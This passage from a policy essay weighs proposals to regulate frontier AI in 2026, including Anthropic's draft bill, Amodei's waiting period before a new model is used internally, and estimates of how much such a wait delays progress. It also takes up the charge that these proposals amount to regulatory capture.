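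Anthropic's draft bill repeats the mistake of OpenAI's 2019 list of misuses, which left out some of the worst harms. A short list does more damage in a statute than in a blog post. The draft lists three dangers, and adding a fourth would take another act of Congress because the Commerce Department could never set its own standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. States would keep their child safety laws, so they could still address some of the harms that OpenAI missed.

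The two bills and Amodei's plan are also an awkward fit for open-weight models. A company can show a regulator that safeguards work on a model it hosts, but not that they will stay on a model anyone can download and alter. Requiring better safeguards for more capable models could therefore prevent American companies from publishing those models' weights, even though nobody has proposed a ban and the public could still download a Chinese model.

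A crackdown on distillation avoids that problem because it restricts copying rather than publishing. It assumes that copying is what keeps the lag short, and it does nothing about developers who catch up in other ways.

### How would a wait use up a four-month lead?

Amodei has acknowledged that there is little time. According to Parekh's summary, he says the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of each other and seldom more than a year ahead of China. Most 2026 estimates of the lag for open-weight models fall between two and seven months. Four months, or about 120 days, is a reasonable figure for an example.

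Suppose an American company finishes training a model on 1 January 2027, and a competitor will publish the weights of an equally capable model on 1 May. The American company can delay its release by 90 days and meanwhile let selected defenders use the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The defenders then have from January until May to repair their software, if the version on sale from April has safeguards that work. The company loses three months of sales but no research time, because its own staff can use the model from the first day. By May it may be further ahead of its competitor than it was in January.

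Under a wait on internal use, the company could put the model on sale on 1 January but couldn't use it to improve later models until 2 March (after 60 days) or 1 April (after 90). The wait by itself gives defenders no head start, because attackers can sign up for the model on the same day. It does give people more time to study the current model and strengthen the controls on it before the next one arrives.

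Waiting to use a new model delays research by much less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose the previous model makes them twice as fast as they would be without AI, and the new one would make them two and a half times as fast. In 90 days with the old model, they do work that would have taken 72 days with the new one. The wait therefore sets them back 18 days, or 15% of the company's 120-day lead. A 60-day wait would set them back 12 days. The company would lose more time if the new model were a bigger improvement, but a wait is also most valuable in that case.

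These losses add up over several models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

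If 126 days is about right, a 60-day rule would eventually erase a four-month lead over any competitor that wasn't delayed. American companies would keep part of their lead if it were longer to begin with or if their competitors slowed down too. In either case, the wait would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks even that would be too short. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because he doubts anyone will know how to build superintelligence safely within two years.

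Delaying training doesn't gain much time either if everything else continues. Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. The comparison assumes that only stopping is worthwhile, but a short wait also lets a company find out whether it can keep a model away from its own researchers, which nobody has had to do at this scale.

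In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the forum user annawang (2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights, to prove which version it had on that date. The developer would then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, which could start at ten and rise to 90. The restriction would cover all other internal work, not just AI research. Developers could continue training during the wait, since otherwise they would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

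### How much power should governments get, and when?

Clark's warning in his 2024 essay on GPT-2 that "policy is a ratchet" applies to several of these proposals. He meant that governments rarely give power back once they have it. His cautionary example was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which seems to have discouraged the building of reactors in the United States. He increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI development, make large open models harder to release, or temporarily stop development worldwide. He therefore preferred measures that would be useful in any future, such as government measurement of AI's abilities and spread.

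Government measurement has done well by this standard. AISI and CAISI could test GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without first settling how harmful open models were, and both sides of that argument now use such results. The July letter, which Clark signed, also fits his advice. Tools for checking how fast companies are developing AI would be useful whether or not anybody decides to slow that development, though the letter doesn't commit anyone to using them.

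Amodei's plan fits less well. It includes licensed testers and a power to block training, and an agency could lengthen the waiting period "substantially" at its own discretion. This is close to what Clark warned about, though Amodei heads Clark's own company. But Clark also wrote in 2024 that significant regulation might be necessary if AI kept improving as he expected, although he doubted that anyone had properly worked out how much liberty would be lost and how many opportunities missed. According to Hashim, by October 2026 Clark thought AI might be able to improve itself without human help within a year.

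The best argument against waiting for more certainty is that open-weight models now catch up with closed ones much faster. They took 16 months to match GPT-4, so a government could have studied it for a year and still acted before its abilities spread. The lag is now four months, so a year of study would end too late. The FRONTIER Act started as a discussion draft in June 2026, and Congress still hadn't passed it in December. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. If legislators start work only after a model has proved dangerous, people will probably be able to download an equivalent before the law takes effect.

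Amodei made a similar argument in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) summarises the essay as saying that companies such as Anthropic used to ask only for modest measures that kept options open, because policymakers judged AI by what it could do at the time. Amodei thinks the evidence is now strong enough to ask for more.

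Whether he is right depends on the danger. The evidence for hacking is much stronger than anything OpenAI had for its warnings about GPT-2, but it is thinner for AI that builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei accepts that no model can do this yet, so the waiting period, like the decision to withhold GPT-2, is a precaution against something that people expect but haven't seen. Unlike that decision, it would do little harm if they turn out to be wrong, because a few weeks' delay to each new model is easy to reverse, at least if the agency in charge can't extend it forever.

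Congress could meet much of Clark's objection by granting powers early but keeping them narrow. For example, it could let an agency block a model only after tests had shown a specified ability, and have that power expire after three years unless renewed. The agency could then act within the lag without having a permanent licence to regulate everything. Anthropic's October draft is also cautious, giving the government very little power, as Clark would want, but it goes wrong by removing most of the states' power and leaving nobody able to update the rules.

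### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). He meant that Anthropic was using regulation to serve its own interests. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) spells out the suspicion that the leading companies want to cement their position and block new competitors.

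This suspicion predates the plan. In June, Anthropic called for preparations for a coordinated slowdown, days after confidentially filing to go public. Scientific American reported that sceptics saw the call as business strategy. One of them was Mark Riedl, who in 2019 had called the GPT-2 episode a triple win for OpenAI and now accused the big companies of joining a "hype train". Amodei answered such charges in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that Anthropic had always argued for regulation, even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture.

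Anthropic's voluntary measures are somewhat better evidence than its record of advocacy, because a six-week delay gives up part of its lead when competitors are only a few months behind. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Competitors have also backed limits, which is odd if the purpose is to give Anthropic an advantage. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want laboratories to prove that their safety measures work before building more capable systems. However, all of these companies are already at the frontier, so a rule that kept others out would benefit them all.

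Other critics think Anthropic's rules would be too weak. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry can't restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Like Gyges, Karpf thinks that outside monitoring needs government power behind it. The leaked draft supports this criticism better than it supports Sacks's. A company trying to burden its rivals would hardly make it so difficult for the government to block a model. Anthropic had recently been subject to government orders, and the draft looks more like the company's attempt to protect itself from them.

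The charge is more convincing for some competitors than for others. Amodei's rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so a start-up would face few of the costs until it had nearly caught up. Amazon has more reason to worry, because it can't monitor the people who download its open-weight model, Ergo.
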